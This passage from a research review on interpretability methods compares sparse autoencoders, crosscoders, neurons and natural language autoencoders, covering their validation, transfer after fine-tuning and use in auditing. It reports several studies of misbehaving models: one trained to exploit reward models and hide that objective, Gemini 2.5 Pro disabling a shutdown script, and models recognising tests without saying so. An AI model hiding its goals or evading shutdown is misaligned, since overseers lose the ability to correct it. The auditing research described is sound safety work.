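Peng and colleagues overstate their case when they say their distinction "cleanly separates" the negative results from the positive ones. Finding a spurious correlation or a set of bad labels is also discovery, since nobody specifies the flaw in advance, yet Kantamneni and colleagues found simple methods about as good for both. Movva is also a lead author on both the paper making the argument and its main example. The argument fits the evidence better as a statement about where rival methods are weak than as a general rule about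 where sparse autoencoders do better.

### The auditing game

The best-known test of finding something unknown inside a language model is Anthropic's 2025 exercise, described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. Researchers trained a model to exploit flaws in reward models, the programs that score answers during training, and to conceal this. Four teams who did not know the objective then investigated the model. Three found it, using methods that included sparse autoencoders, attempts to provoke revealing behaviour, and searches of the training data. The fourth team, which could only send the model prompts and read its replies, did not find it.

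We can learn more about access than about autoencoders from this comparison. The successful teams had several kinds of evidence that the fourth lacked, and no team had everything except the latents. There were also only four teams, so if one failed for an unrelated reason, such as bad luck, there was a one in four chance that it would be the team with the least access.

A follow-up study of eight techniques is more informative. According to the summary in *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2025), analysing the training data and analysing latents worked best. Searching the data by keyword required the auditor to know what to look for. Latents can suggest where to start, because an auditor can check which ones are active on a suspicious reply, read their descriptions and then search the data for the same theme. But the people who ran the follow-up already knew the hidden objective, which makes it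 much easier to recognise a relevant latent among dozens of others.

The exercise was probably easier than a real audit in one way, because the researchers had planted the objective partly through artificial documents, which left clear evidence in the data. Unwanted behaviour in a real model might come from many diffuse influences. The exercise was harder in another way, because they had trained the model to hide its objective. One of the promising techniques needed no access to activations. The auditor got the model to play a character other than its usual assistant, and this character shared the model's knowledge but not its tendency to hide the objective.

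Later audits confirm that looking inside a model can help, but they give less support to sparse autoencoders in particular. In the work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a plain steering vector was enough. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons helped an auditor uncover hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) reports that auditing agents did better with a tool that translates activations directly into sentences. To isolate what latents add, researchers would have to compare similar auditors with and without a dictionary, give them the same model, data and time, and repeat the test over many hidden objectives.

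### How the laboratories have responded

Google DeepMind's team decided in early 2025 to deprioritize sparse autoencoders. In December, Nanda and colleagues described the decision as part of a wider shift from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks to working on problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI.

The team mainly regrets how it measured progress on sparse autoencoders, which it worked on for much of 2024. It judged them by how well they reconstructed activations at a given sparsity. Reconstruction improved, but nobody could say what a smaller error meant for understanding a model, or how small the error had to be. The team learned far more from what it calls proxy tasks, which have a measurable outcome and stand in for a real goal. It concluded from them that sparse autoencoders had some use but did not justify the amount of work the field was putting into them. The team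 is still interested in using autoencoders, for example to find signs that a model is scheming, but not in reducing reconstruction error for its own sake.

The post also recommends trying the simplest method first. In one of the team's investigations, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. The researchers read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused about whether the maths or the shutdown took priority. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown came first, the model always complied, so they didn't need to examine its activations.

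Anthropic's interpretability team has moved in a similar direction, for partly different reasons. Its long-term aim had been to break models down into interpretable components and describe how these interact. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey wrote that over the past year the team had turned substantially towards research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and towards describing what models do at other levels of abstraction. One reason Lindsey gives is a growing need to investigate real misbehaviour, such as cyber exploits against real systems and attempts to cover up disallowed actions. Another is that newer models may reveal less in their written reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps.

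These points make interpretability more urgent and are not evidence against sparse autoencoders, because methods that read activations become more valuable if written reasoning becomes less informative. Anthropic has not abandoned the technique. In its June 2026 *Circuits Updates*, researchers in its fellowship programme presented a new variant and called sparse autoencoders "a valuable tool". A month earlier, Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) had made a more practical criticism, that although such tools had taught the company a great deal, trained researchers still had to interpret their output.

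Some researchers think the reaction against sparse autoencoders has gone too far. In *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, a blogger writing as agarriga calls it "an overcorrection". The blogger argues that sparse autoencoders are the best available attempt to find the concepts a language model uses, that many of their latents are interpretable, and that they have a lot of room to improve, for instance by using earlier tokens to decide which latents should be active. The blogger also acknowledges that the method had not helped at all in their own research on small recurrent networks, which people could analyse by hand. The post argues for further work on the method but offers no new result on a practical task.

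*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects to judging interpretability research by whether it outscores prompting. It argues that interpretability already takes effort that prompting doesn't, and that if it must also score higher, the research that survives will be whatever raises the score, whether or not it helps anyone understand the model better. One commenter on the DeepMind post made the broader point that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance what their discoveries would be useful for.

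Nanda and colleagues partly agree. They accept that undirected research may produce the most important insights, say that their team disagrees about how much of it to do, and want some of the field to continue with it. But they think curiosity already draws more researchers to this work than its results justify. They also say a measurable task need not be narrow. A researcher who claims to understand part of a model can use that understanding to predict something surprising about the model's behaviour, then check the prediction.

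## Do findings carry over to new text and to changed models?

Findings carry over only in part. A latent that detects a property in one dataset often fails on another. After further training, a dictionary usually still reconstructs the model's activations, but its latents may be active in different places. This limits how long a finding stays useful, because developers fine-tune models and replace them within months.

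### New text

Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, looked for latents that predict whether a question is answerable, meaning that the model has enough information to answer it. They searched the 131,000 latents of a Gemma Scope autoencoder for the best predictors on 2,000 examples from SQuAD, in which a passage may or may not contain the answer. They then tested these latents on other kinds of question, such as what n × t is when only the value of n is given, or how old a person is who doesn't exist.

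On new SQuAD questions, the best latents were about 80 per cent accurate and an ordinary probe about 90. Results elsewhere were uneven:

- On the equations, several latents and the probe did well.
- On IDK, another set of passages and questions, a few latents matched the probe.
- On questions about celebrities, a few latents did well and the probe did badly.
- On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the latents did badly.

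The few successes are of limited use, because someone with only SQuAD data wouldn't know which latents would carry over. Probes were no more reliable, since their accuracy on the new datasets varied a lot depending on which SQuAD questions they were trained on. Rewording the prompt made little difference to either method.

Heindrich and colleagues found a latent with over 80 per cent accuracy for each dataset when they searched the datasets separately. They conclude that good latents exist and the standard search misses them. But we would also expect a different good latent for each dataset if the model had several narrow features and no general one for answerability.

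### From base model to chat model

Developers make a chat model by training a base model, which has only learned to predict text, on conversations and feedback. Training a new dictionary takes a lot of compute, so researchers often reuse the one trained on the base model. For instance, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) applies a dictionary of 2.1 million latents from the GPT-4o base model to later versions of that model.

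Early tests in 2024 supported this practice. On the chat version of Mistral-7B, reconstructions from the base dictionary raised the prediction loss from 1.70 to 1.80, almost the same as the 1.78 from a dictionary trained on the chat version. The difference in explained variance was larger, with 61 per cent for the base dictionary and 69 per cent for the chat dictionary. These figures exclude a small share of unusually large activations. The base dictionary for the first Gemma 2B failed on the chat version, whose weights had changed unusually much in chat training. *Gemma Scope* (2024) reports a similarly small loss for Gemma 2 9B, and suggests that fine-tuning mostly changes the weight of existing features. In *DLM-Scope* (2026), which studies a model that generates text by diffusion, base dictionaries worked on the chat version at every tested layer except the deepest.

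*Feature Drift* (Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test on six models at three depths. Switching from web text to chats increased the unexplained variance by about 5 per cent, more than the further 2 to 3 per cent added by switching to the chat model.

Good reconstruction did not mean that the same latents were active. Galichin and colleagues looked at the 13 to 17 per cent of tokens on which the two models' activations differed most, and calculated

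overlap = latents active in both models / latents active in either

The overlap was between 0.1 and 0.5. Each activation has 100 active latents, so the two models shared about 18 to 67. Some of this turnover may come from the TopK rule, which can switch a latent off when its value barely changes. A useful baseline would be the overlap after a small random change to the base model's activations.

Galichin and colleagues use the term "feature drift" for directions that stay useful after fine-tuning but change in when they are active. In their case study of refusals, some latents became active on harmful requests only in the chat model, and editing these latents affected whether the model refused. A label written for such a latent in the base model would not describe its new role.

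*SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026) cites *Gemma Scope* for the claim that a latent usually keeps its concept after fine-tuning. But the transfer test in *Gemma Scope* measured reconstruction and prediction loss, which can both stay good even if different latents become active.

### How much does further training change?

Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, seems to have little effect on which latents are active most often. *SAEPO* (2026) compares Qwen3-1.7B before and after such training on the same maths and code text. Between 94.3 and 97.1 per cent of the 1,000 most frequently active latents stayed in the top 1,000. This measure excludes rare latents, and a latent could stay in the top 1,000 while becoming active on different tokens. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports similarly small changes, concentrated in a few late-layer features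 for answer format.

Results for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, are less consistent. *SAE as a Crystal Ball* reports that training on maths mainly changed a small set of latents. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) reports that supervised fine-tuning quickly added many features and discarded many old ones, while reinforcement learning added few but kept changing which ones mattered most. Fine-tuning can also affect findings unrelated to the training task. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) found that features for code changed even when the task involved no explicit programming.

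A dictionary trained only on the base model tends to understate novelty, because it may have no latent for a feature that appears later. Training a second dictionary on the new version tends to overstate novelty, because the two dictionaries can differ even where the model has not changed. In *Tracking Universal Features Through Fine-Tuning and Model Merging* (2024), only 959 features of a small model of Python code survived fine-tuning, but each model had its own dictionary, so some of the apparent loss may come from the dictionaries. Paulo and Belrose found that 30 to 42 per cent of latents matched between dictionaries that differed only in their random seed. If 42 per cent match between seeds and 35 per cent match between versions, the update accounts for only a small part of the mismatch.

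### Crosscoders

A crosscoder avoids separate dictionaries by learning one for both models. Each latent has a single value f for a given input, but a base direction b and a chat direction c. Leaving out constants, the reconstructions are

base activation ≈ f₁b₁ + f₂b₂ + …

chat activation ≈ f₁c₁ + f₂c₂ + …

If a latent's base direction has a length near zero, the latent appears to be "chat-only", a concept that fine-tuning introduced. Anthropic researchers proposed the method in 2024 and found such latents. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, repeated the analysis on Gemma 2 2B and found that most of the apparently new latents were not specific to the chat model. They traced the error to the sparsity penalty, which for each latent is

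λ × f × (length of b + length of c)

The penalty can erase a weak base direction. Suppose a feature contributes 0.2 to the chat activation and 0.1 to the base activation. With λ = 0.2, the penalty lowers each contribution by 0.1, as in the earlier example with one model. The chat contribution falls to 0.1 and the base contribution to 0, so a feature that the base model has at half strength looks new in the chat model. Minder and colleagues call this complete shrinkage.

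The penalty can also split a shared feature into two latents, an effect called latent decoupling. One shared latent with two directions of length one costs λ × f × (1 + 1). A chat-only latent and a base-only latent, each with one direction of length one, cost λ × f × 1 each. The total penalty and the reconstructions are the same in both cases, so the loss does not favour the shared latent.

To detect both errors, Minder and colleagues find the multiple β of a latent's chat contribution that best fits each model's activations:

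ratio = β for the base model / β for the chat model

A ratio near 0 means the latent is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means both models have it equally. The ratio is 0.5 in the shrinkage example. They also compute the ratio separately for the reconstruction error, which contains the shrunken features, and for the reconstruction, which contains the decoupled ones.

The repair replaces the penalty with BatchTopK. This removes the pressure to shorten directions, and splitting a shared feature now uses up two of the limited number of active latents instead of one. Most chat-only latents in the repaired crosscoder passed the check, including latents for false statements by the user and for questions about the model's own experiences.

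Minder and colleagues then added latents' chat contributions to the base model's activations and ran the result through the rest of the chat model. Over nine consecutive tokens early in each response, the more chat-specific half of 3,176 candidate latents closed 50 per cent of the gap between the models' predictions, compared with 6 per cent for the other half. But over full responses, the reconstruction error contained at least as much of the difference between the models as the latents did. Minder and colleagues also acknowledge that a crosscoder cannot distinguish a new feature from an old one that has become active in new places. Some "new" latents may therefore be cases of feature drift.

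### Features during training

Researchers can follow features for longer by using checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) trained crosscoders on checkpoints of three models and measured how much each latent helped with subject-verb agreement. Pythia-1B's accuracy rose from about 50 per cent to over 90 per cent by 4 billion tokens of training, then stayed level through 286 billion. Many important latents mattered at both points, but others mattered mainly at one. A latent for prepositions had 99 per cent of its measured effect at the last of three checkpoints.

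A steady test score is therefore poor evidence that the features behind it have stayed the same. But some of the apparent change in features could be an artefact, because these crosscoders used the kind of penalty that Minder and colleagues criticise.

Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Features have life history. And we should care*, trained separate autoencoders at seven checkpoints and matched latents across checkpoints if their activity correlated at 0.5 or more. In Pythia-160M, 43 per cent of the latents that were most broadly active after 1,000 steps could be followed to the end of training, compared with 0.6 per cent of the most narrowly active ones. Both figures may be lower because the autoencoders were trained only briefly.

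About 50 long-lived latents settled early into a stable pattern of activity, but their directions kept changing. Putting the early directions back into the final dictionary did about as much damage as removing the latents. A description of when a latent is active could therefore outlast a steering vector made from its direction. Ablating the long-lived latents with the clearest labels all at once had almost no measurable effect on the model's predictions.

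### Other models and other teams

Some structure carries over even between models of different sizes. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, fitted a map from a small model's activations to a larger one's:

large activation ≈ A × small activation + constant

Multiplying a latent's direction by A gives a candidate direction in the larger model. Starting from dictionaries transferred this way cut the compute needed to train dictionaries on the larger model by about 50 per cent. This is evidence that the two models have similar representations overall, but a researcher would still have to test each label again on the larger model.

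Outside teams can rarely check a famous feature directly, because companies seldom release the model. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) tried to reproduce Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet results on Llama 3.1 8B, using public autoencoders. They found a latent that activated on mentions of coffee in English, German and Japanese. Strengthening it changed the model's answer about its favourite drink from a margarita to coffee.

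Other latents did not fit their labels. One labelled "references to coffee" was also active on "coffin", and suppressing it led the model to write "casket" instead. Another, labelled as exposure to hazards or influential experiences, was active on photographic exposure. Ronge and colleagues chose these examples by hand, so the examples don't show how common such failures are. Their work supports the general method, but it cannot confirm or refute any particular feature of Claude.

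### A record for the next version

No study described above tests both the descriptions and the effects of a representative set of labelled latents against null baselines, then repeats those tests on the next release. The refusal study comes closest, but it selected latents for their activity on harmful requests. Stecher and colleagues predict that fine-tuning rotates directions while preserving activity patterns, but they did not test this. None of the studies tests successive commercial models, which may not share a base model.

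Such a test needs a detailed record of the original finding. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend recording the model version, layer, data, method of selecting latents and procedure for interventions. For the invented sarcasm latent, a record and its recheck might look like this:

| Item | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Layer | 20 | 20 |
| Dictionary | Saved file with 65,536 latents, including 812's weights | Same file |
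| Text | 1,000 pairs of hotel reviews, one sarcastic and one sincere | Same pairs |
| Selection | Best latent on separate reviews | None: latent 812 again |
| Pairs in which the sarcastic review gets the higher value | 82% | 74% |
| Null baseline: best latent from a randomised model | 61% | 60% |
| Sarcastic reviews above the activity threshold of 2.0 | 64% | 31% |
| Fall in accuracy on sarcastic reviews after ablation | 6 points | 1 point |
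| Null baseline: ablating latents of similar activity and size | 1 point | 1 point |

With 1,000 pairs, the margins of error on 82 and 74 per cent are about 2.4 and 2.7 percentage points. The description has become less accurate but is still clearly more accurate than its baseline. A filter using the old threshold would miss most sarcastic reviews, so an engineer would have to reset the threshold. The claim that the model depends on latent 812 no longer has support.

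If the description had failed too, the researcher could train a new dictionary on version 2 and look for a similar latent. A match would suggest that the old dictionary was out of date, but the lack of one would be harder to interpret, because many latents have no match even when only the seed changes. Training several dictionaries on each version would help to show whether the latent was missing because of the change in the model or the change of seed.

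A concept activation vector is in one respect easier to recheck on a new model than a sparse autoencoder latent. The researcher can train a new vector using the same photographs or passages that define the concept, and doesn't have to decide which new latent matches the old one.

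## Is a sparse list of directions the right description of a model?

A claim such as "latent 812 represents sarcasm" could pass every test so far and still stop being useful if researchers found a better unit than the latent. A dictionary has one direction per latent, so it has no single entry for a feature that needs a plane or a curve. In late 2026 the company Goodfire argued that researchers can interpret the model's own neurons without a dictionary. Anthropic has trained models to describe activations in English without a list of features.

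### Features that need several dimensions

Days of the week are the standard example. In *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear* (2024), Engels and colleagues found that some language models place them around a circle. If Monday is day 0, then day n lies at

(cos(n × 360°/7), sin(n × 360°/7))

Moving forward five days is a turn of 5 × 360°/7 ≈ 257°. Starting from Thursday, at 154°, this gives 411°, which is the same angle as 51°, or Tuesday, so the week wraps around without an extra step. When Engels and colleagues edited the circular part of the activations, the models' answers to calendar questions changed accordingly.

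A sparse autoencoder can represent these seven points with one latent per day. Every reconstruction is exact, only one latent is active at a time, and the label "Thursday" is correct. But the labels leave out how the directions are arranged, which the arithmetic relies on. An analyst has to recover that arrangement from the angles between the directions.

Quantities that vary continuously are harder to describe with a sparse list of directions. Suppose n latents are evenly spaced around a circle and only one may be active. A point on the circle halfway between two of them loses sin²(180°/n) of its squared length, which is 15 per cent for 8 latents and 4 per cent for 16. A second active latent would remove the error but make the code less sparse. Anthropic's *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2025) describes a real case of a model representing how many characters it has written on a line.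 The counts lie along a curve, and each latent covers a stretch of it.

Reconstruction error also has a structure that missing features don't fully explain. In *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), Engels, Riggs and Tegmark found that larger autoencoders mostly did poorly on the same text as smaller ones. If small dictionaries were the only problem, larger ones should steadily fix these failures. A linear function of the original activation could predict part of the error, but another part could not be predicted this way and remained as dictionaries grew. Curved features and imperfect encoders are possible causes.

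### The case for ordinary neurons

Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools, made its case in an essay and a research article in October and November 2026. The company benefits if customers believe models are readable, but it doesn't obviously benefit if they prefer neurons to latents.

Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for mixed neurons in the image classifier InceptionV1. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata changed the architecture in ways that help deep layers learn, kept the size and training data the same, and found that 99 to 100 per cent of last-layer neurons became easy to interpret. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also easy to interpret. Smaller versions had broader neurons, such as one for all cars, where larger versions had neurons for particular kinds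 of car. This difference is Cammarata's most relevant evidence, because superposition predicts that a network short of neurons will combine unrelated things in the same neuron.

Cammarata also re-examined the circuit that had introduced the idea of superposition, in which a car feature seemed to spread into several dog neurons. No later neuron takes that combination of dog neurons as input, so the network was probably not storing the car feature in them.

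Cammarata gives rough figures from preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, counting each neuron's positive and negative extremes separately. About 90 per cent of these extremes had one main job, 7 per cent had two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent were not yet understood. Cammarata attributes most apparent mixtures to gradual growth. For example, a neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

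The figures depend on how many weak activations the rater considers and what counts as one job, as Cammarata acknowledges. Raters can also use a story about gradual growth to connect many things after the fact. Observing the growth during training is better evidence. A useful control would be to give raters passages from several neurons and see how often they still find a connection.

A model could have readable neurons and still have superposition elsewhere. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes superposition from single neurons responding to several concepts. In GPT-2, for example, each MLP has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. If every neuron had its own concept, the stream would receive more concepts than it has dimensions, which is superposition. Goodfire's argument is therefore stronger against dictionaries for MLP neurons than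 against dictionaries for the residual stream.

### How good are the neuron descriptions?

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested Goodfire's view on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that uses only some of its groups of neurons for each token. Setting the weakest 92.2 per cent of activations in those groups to zero raised the prediction loss by 2.9 per cent.

Without sparsity, deleting all but the strongest 7.8 per cent of values would remove most of the signal. A random mixture of many neurons would have values that roughly follow a bell curve, and the strongest 7.8 per cent would hold only about 38 per cent of the total squared size. The small rise in loss therefore suggests that the neurons are sparse. Repeating the ablation after a random rotation would test this directly.

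Tigges and colleagues then traced which components drive each neuron and which use its output, and grouped its activations by the role they play. Most neurons had one role, or one that mattered far more than the others. AI agents also wrote descriptions of the neurons, which did well on three tests:

- A judge model used them to tell passages that activate a neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy.
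- Simulated activations restored 73 per cent of the damage from removing a neuron, as a share of the most that could be restored.
- A model used the descriptions to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The 95 per cent figure has the same weaknesses as many scores for latents. Random text seldom resembles what a neuron responds to, and if the neuron is rarely active, even an accurate description can produce mostly false positives on ordinary text. The simulation test is more demanding because it checks whether the predicted activity can perform the neuron's function, but it covers only strong activations.

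Tigges and colleagues used random-direction baselines when analysing neurons' roles, but their abstract gives none for the description scores. Neurons did poorly in earlier comparisons. In *SAE-Audit*, names held up for neurons only slightly more often than for random directions, and much less often than for latents. *Autointerpretation finds sparse coding beats alternatives* found that learned features beat both neurons and random directions, even without the learned threshold that filters out weak activations. The newer results may differ because of the model, the focus on strong activations or the better descriptions. Only a test of neurons, latents and random directions on the same model would show which.

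The results could also depend on the choice of text. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) praises the work but asks whether its results would hold for gibberish, jailbreaks, system prompts and patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt. The post reports no such tests. These cases matter most for safety, because people need explanations most when a model behaves in unfamiliar ways.

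Neurons and latents may also be less distinct than they seem. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) concludes that many transcoder latents are "neurons in disguise", although it also cites standard tests where learned features score higher than neurons for interpretability.

### Natural language autoencoders

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) replaces the list of latents with a passage of English. As Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe it, the method uses two modified copies of the model under study:

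1. The verbalizer receives an activation in the place where a word's embedding would normally go, and writes a description.
2. The reconstructor reads only the description and predicts the activation.
3. Training rewards the verbalizer when the prediction is close, and adjusts the reconstructor to make it closer.

This goal doesn't require readable English, so the researchers first train both copies on text summaries, which Claude Opus 4.5 wrote when asked what a model might be thinking about. A penalty then keeps the verbalizer close to that style. After the first stage, the NLAs explain 30 to 40 per cent of the variance in the activations. The finished NLAs for three Claude models explained 60 to 80 per cent.

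The descriptions do contain information from the activations. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) asked Qwen3-8B to judge a blogger's age, the period of a book or a writer's native language. For almost every wording of the question, Qwen3-8B answered more accurately from NLA descriptions than from the text. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the text alone, so the descriptions revealed information that was detectable in the text but that Qwen3-8B failed to report.

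Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also used an NLA to look for signs that Claude Opus 4.6 recognised tests without saying so. In 10 of 16 evaluations, the NLA's descriptions mentioned testing in more than 5 per cent of transcripts, and in seven of those 10 evaluations the model itself never mentioned it. The rate for ordinary coding sessions was 4 per cent. The descriptions mentioned testing more often when the researchers steered the model towards awareness of testing, and tended to mention it less often when they made the prompts more realistic.

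In their main practical test, AI agents investigated the model with the hidden objective from Anthropic's 2025 auditing exercise. Agents with an NLA could find the root cause without access to the training data, while a sparse autoencoder did not reliably help. Both tools had been trained on generic text that did not include the documents used to plant the objective, but the NLA started as a copy of the audited model, so its weights already contained some information from those documents. The result also depended on the layer, which the researchers chose because earlier work had located the relevant feature there. NLAs trained on a later layer did not reveal the root cause. When agents could search only the part of the data that contained the planted documents, search alone was effective and the NLA added nothing.

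### How a fluent explanation can be wrong

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) argues that an NLA's description can identify an activation without explaining it, much as a serial number can identify a car without explaining how the engine works. Good reconstruction shows that the description contains enough information to identify the activation, but not that its sentences are true.

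*How robust are natural language autoencoders* comes close to providing a null baseline. It compares two NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B, one whose training began with ordinary summaries and one whose training began with summaries that Claude had deliberately made false. The first explained 70 per cent of the variance and the second 68 per cent, although 99.3 per cent of the second one's claims were implausible. The false summaries usually still quoted the last word of the text correctly, which may have been enough for much of the reconstruction. Even in the NLA that began with ordinary summaries, the share of plausible claims fell from 21 to 7.6 per cent during the main stage of training.

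Larger models do better, but still make many false claims. For the Opus 4.6 NLA, the same post reports 64 per cent accuracy for claims about a text's theme and 24 per cent for claims about details. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) checked four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models. The source text contradicted or did not support at least 76 per cent of their claims. Yet a judge shown only the description could pick the text's real continuation from ten options at least 96 per cent of the time. A description can therefore be very informative overall even though most of its claims are unreliable.

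*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) tested individual claims by replacing each with a false alternative. Only about 2 per cent of 1,517 specific claims noticeably affected the reconstruction. The true share is probably higher, because a related test succeeded only 28 per cent of the time in detecting a topic known to be present. In artificial data, Dingeto also found private codes, which are false phrases that the reconstructor had learned to rely on. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of such codes in the Claude NLAs, since paraphrasing a description or translating it into French barely affected the reconstruction.

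Bazzani and Mossing briefly rewarded true claims at the end of training, which substantially improved the accuracy of claims that a judge could check against the text. But nobody can check a claim like "the model believes this is a test" against the text. Šekrst and Geld point out that the tests of evaluation awareness would give the same results if the activation recorded only that a prompt looked artificial.

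Researchers can test a description causally by editing it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description of a planned rhyme, reconstructed both versions and steered Opus 4.6 with the difference. The rhyme changed as intended about half the time. In another experiment, changing "rewarded" to "penalized" affected the model's choice of numbers more than a random vector did, although the behaviour depended on details of the setup. These tests show that the edited text corresponds to a direction that influences the model, but they don't confirm the rest of the description.

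Another test is whether these methods help predict the model's behaviour. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) asked an AI agent to predict whether changing a prompt would change a model's response. In one example, Gemma misread the range of a function in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only one of 30 after the researchers renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". The agent predicted no better with NLAs or sparse autoencoders than with the transcript alone. NLA descriptions often mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but they identified one as the cause of the other for only 0.6 per cent of the changes that altered the response.

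The same researchers checked whether NLAs had suggested surprising explanations in Anthropic's four published case studies. Older Claude models, given only a description of the behaviour, named the reported cause within three guesses at least 60 per cent of the time. This weakens the claim that NLAs were needed to think of those explanations, though they could still help choose between them.

### Three units on the same criteria

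"Open" in this table marks a question that the studies above do not settle.

| Criterion | Latents | Neurons | Natural language autoencoders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Null baseline | Random models can match trained ones on description scores. Some causal tests separate them. | Names did only slightly better than for random directions in *SAE-Audit*. Open: the same test with Goodfire's descriptions. | An NLA started on false statements reconstructs almost as well. Open: how it would do in an audit. |
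| Repeatability | Between 30 and 92 per cent match after retraining. | The neurons are fixed parts of the model. Open: whether separate agents describe them alike. | Some scores are similar across three seeds. Open: whether separately trained NLAs make the same claims. |
| Prediction | Many labels do well against random text and worse on near-misses. No help in predicting the effects of prompt changes. | 95 per cent accuracy against random text. Open: near-misses, unusual text and prompt changes. | Good on general content and poor on details. No help in predicting the effects of prompt changes. |
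| Causal use | Confirmed for some latents, but no better than neurons at locating variables in *MIB*. | Simulated strong activations restore much of a neuron's effect. Open: whether this holds for unusual text. | Edited descriptions can steer a model. Open: whether most individual claims describe anything the model uses. |

Further training also affects the three units differently. A neuron keeps its place in the model, so a researcher can retest it without looking for a match, although its role may have changed. A latent depends on a dictionary trained before the change, which may no longer fit the model. For NLAs, *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied existing verbalizers to copies of a model that had each learned to hint at a different secret word. The descriptions differed between copies even when the text was identical, so the verbalizers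 were using information from the changed activations and not just guessing from the text.
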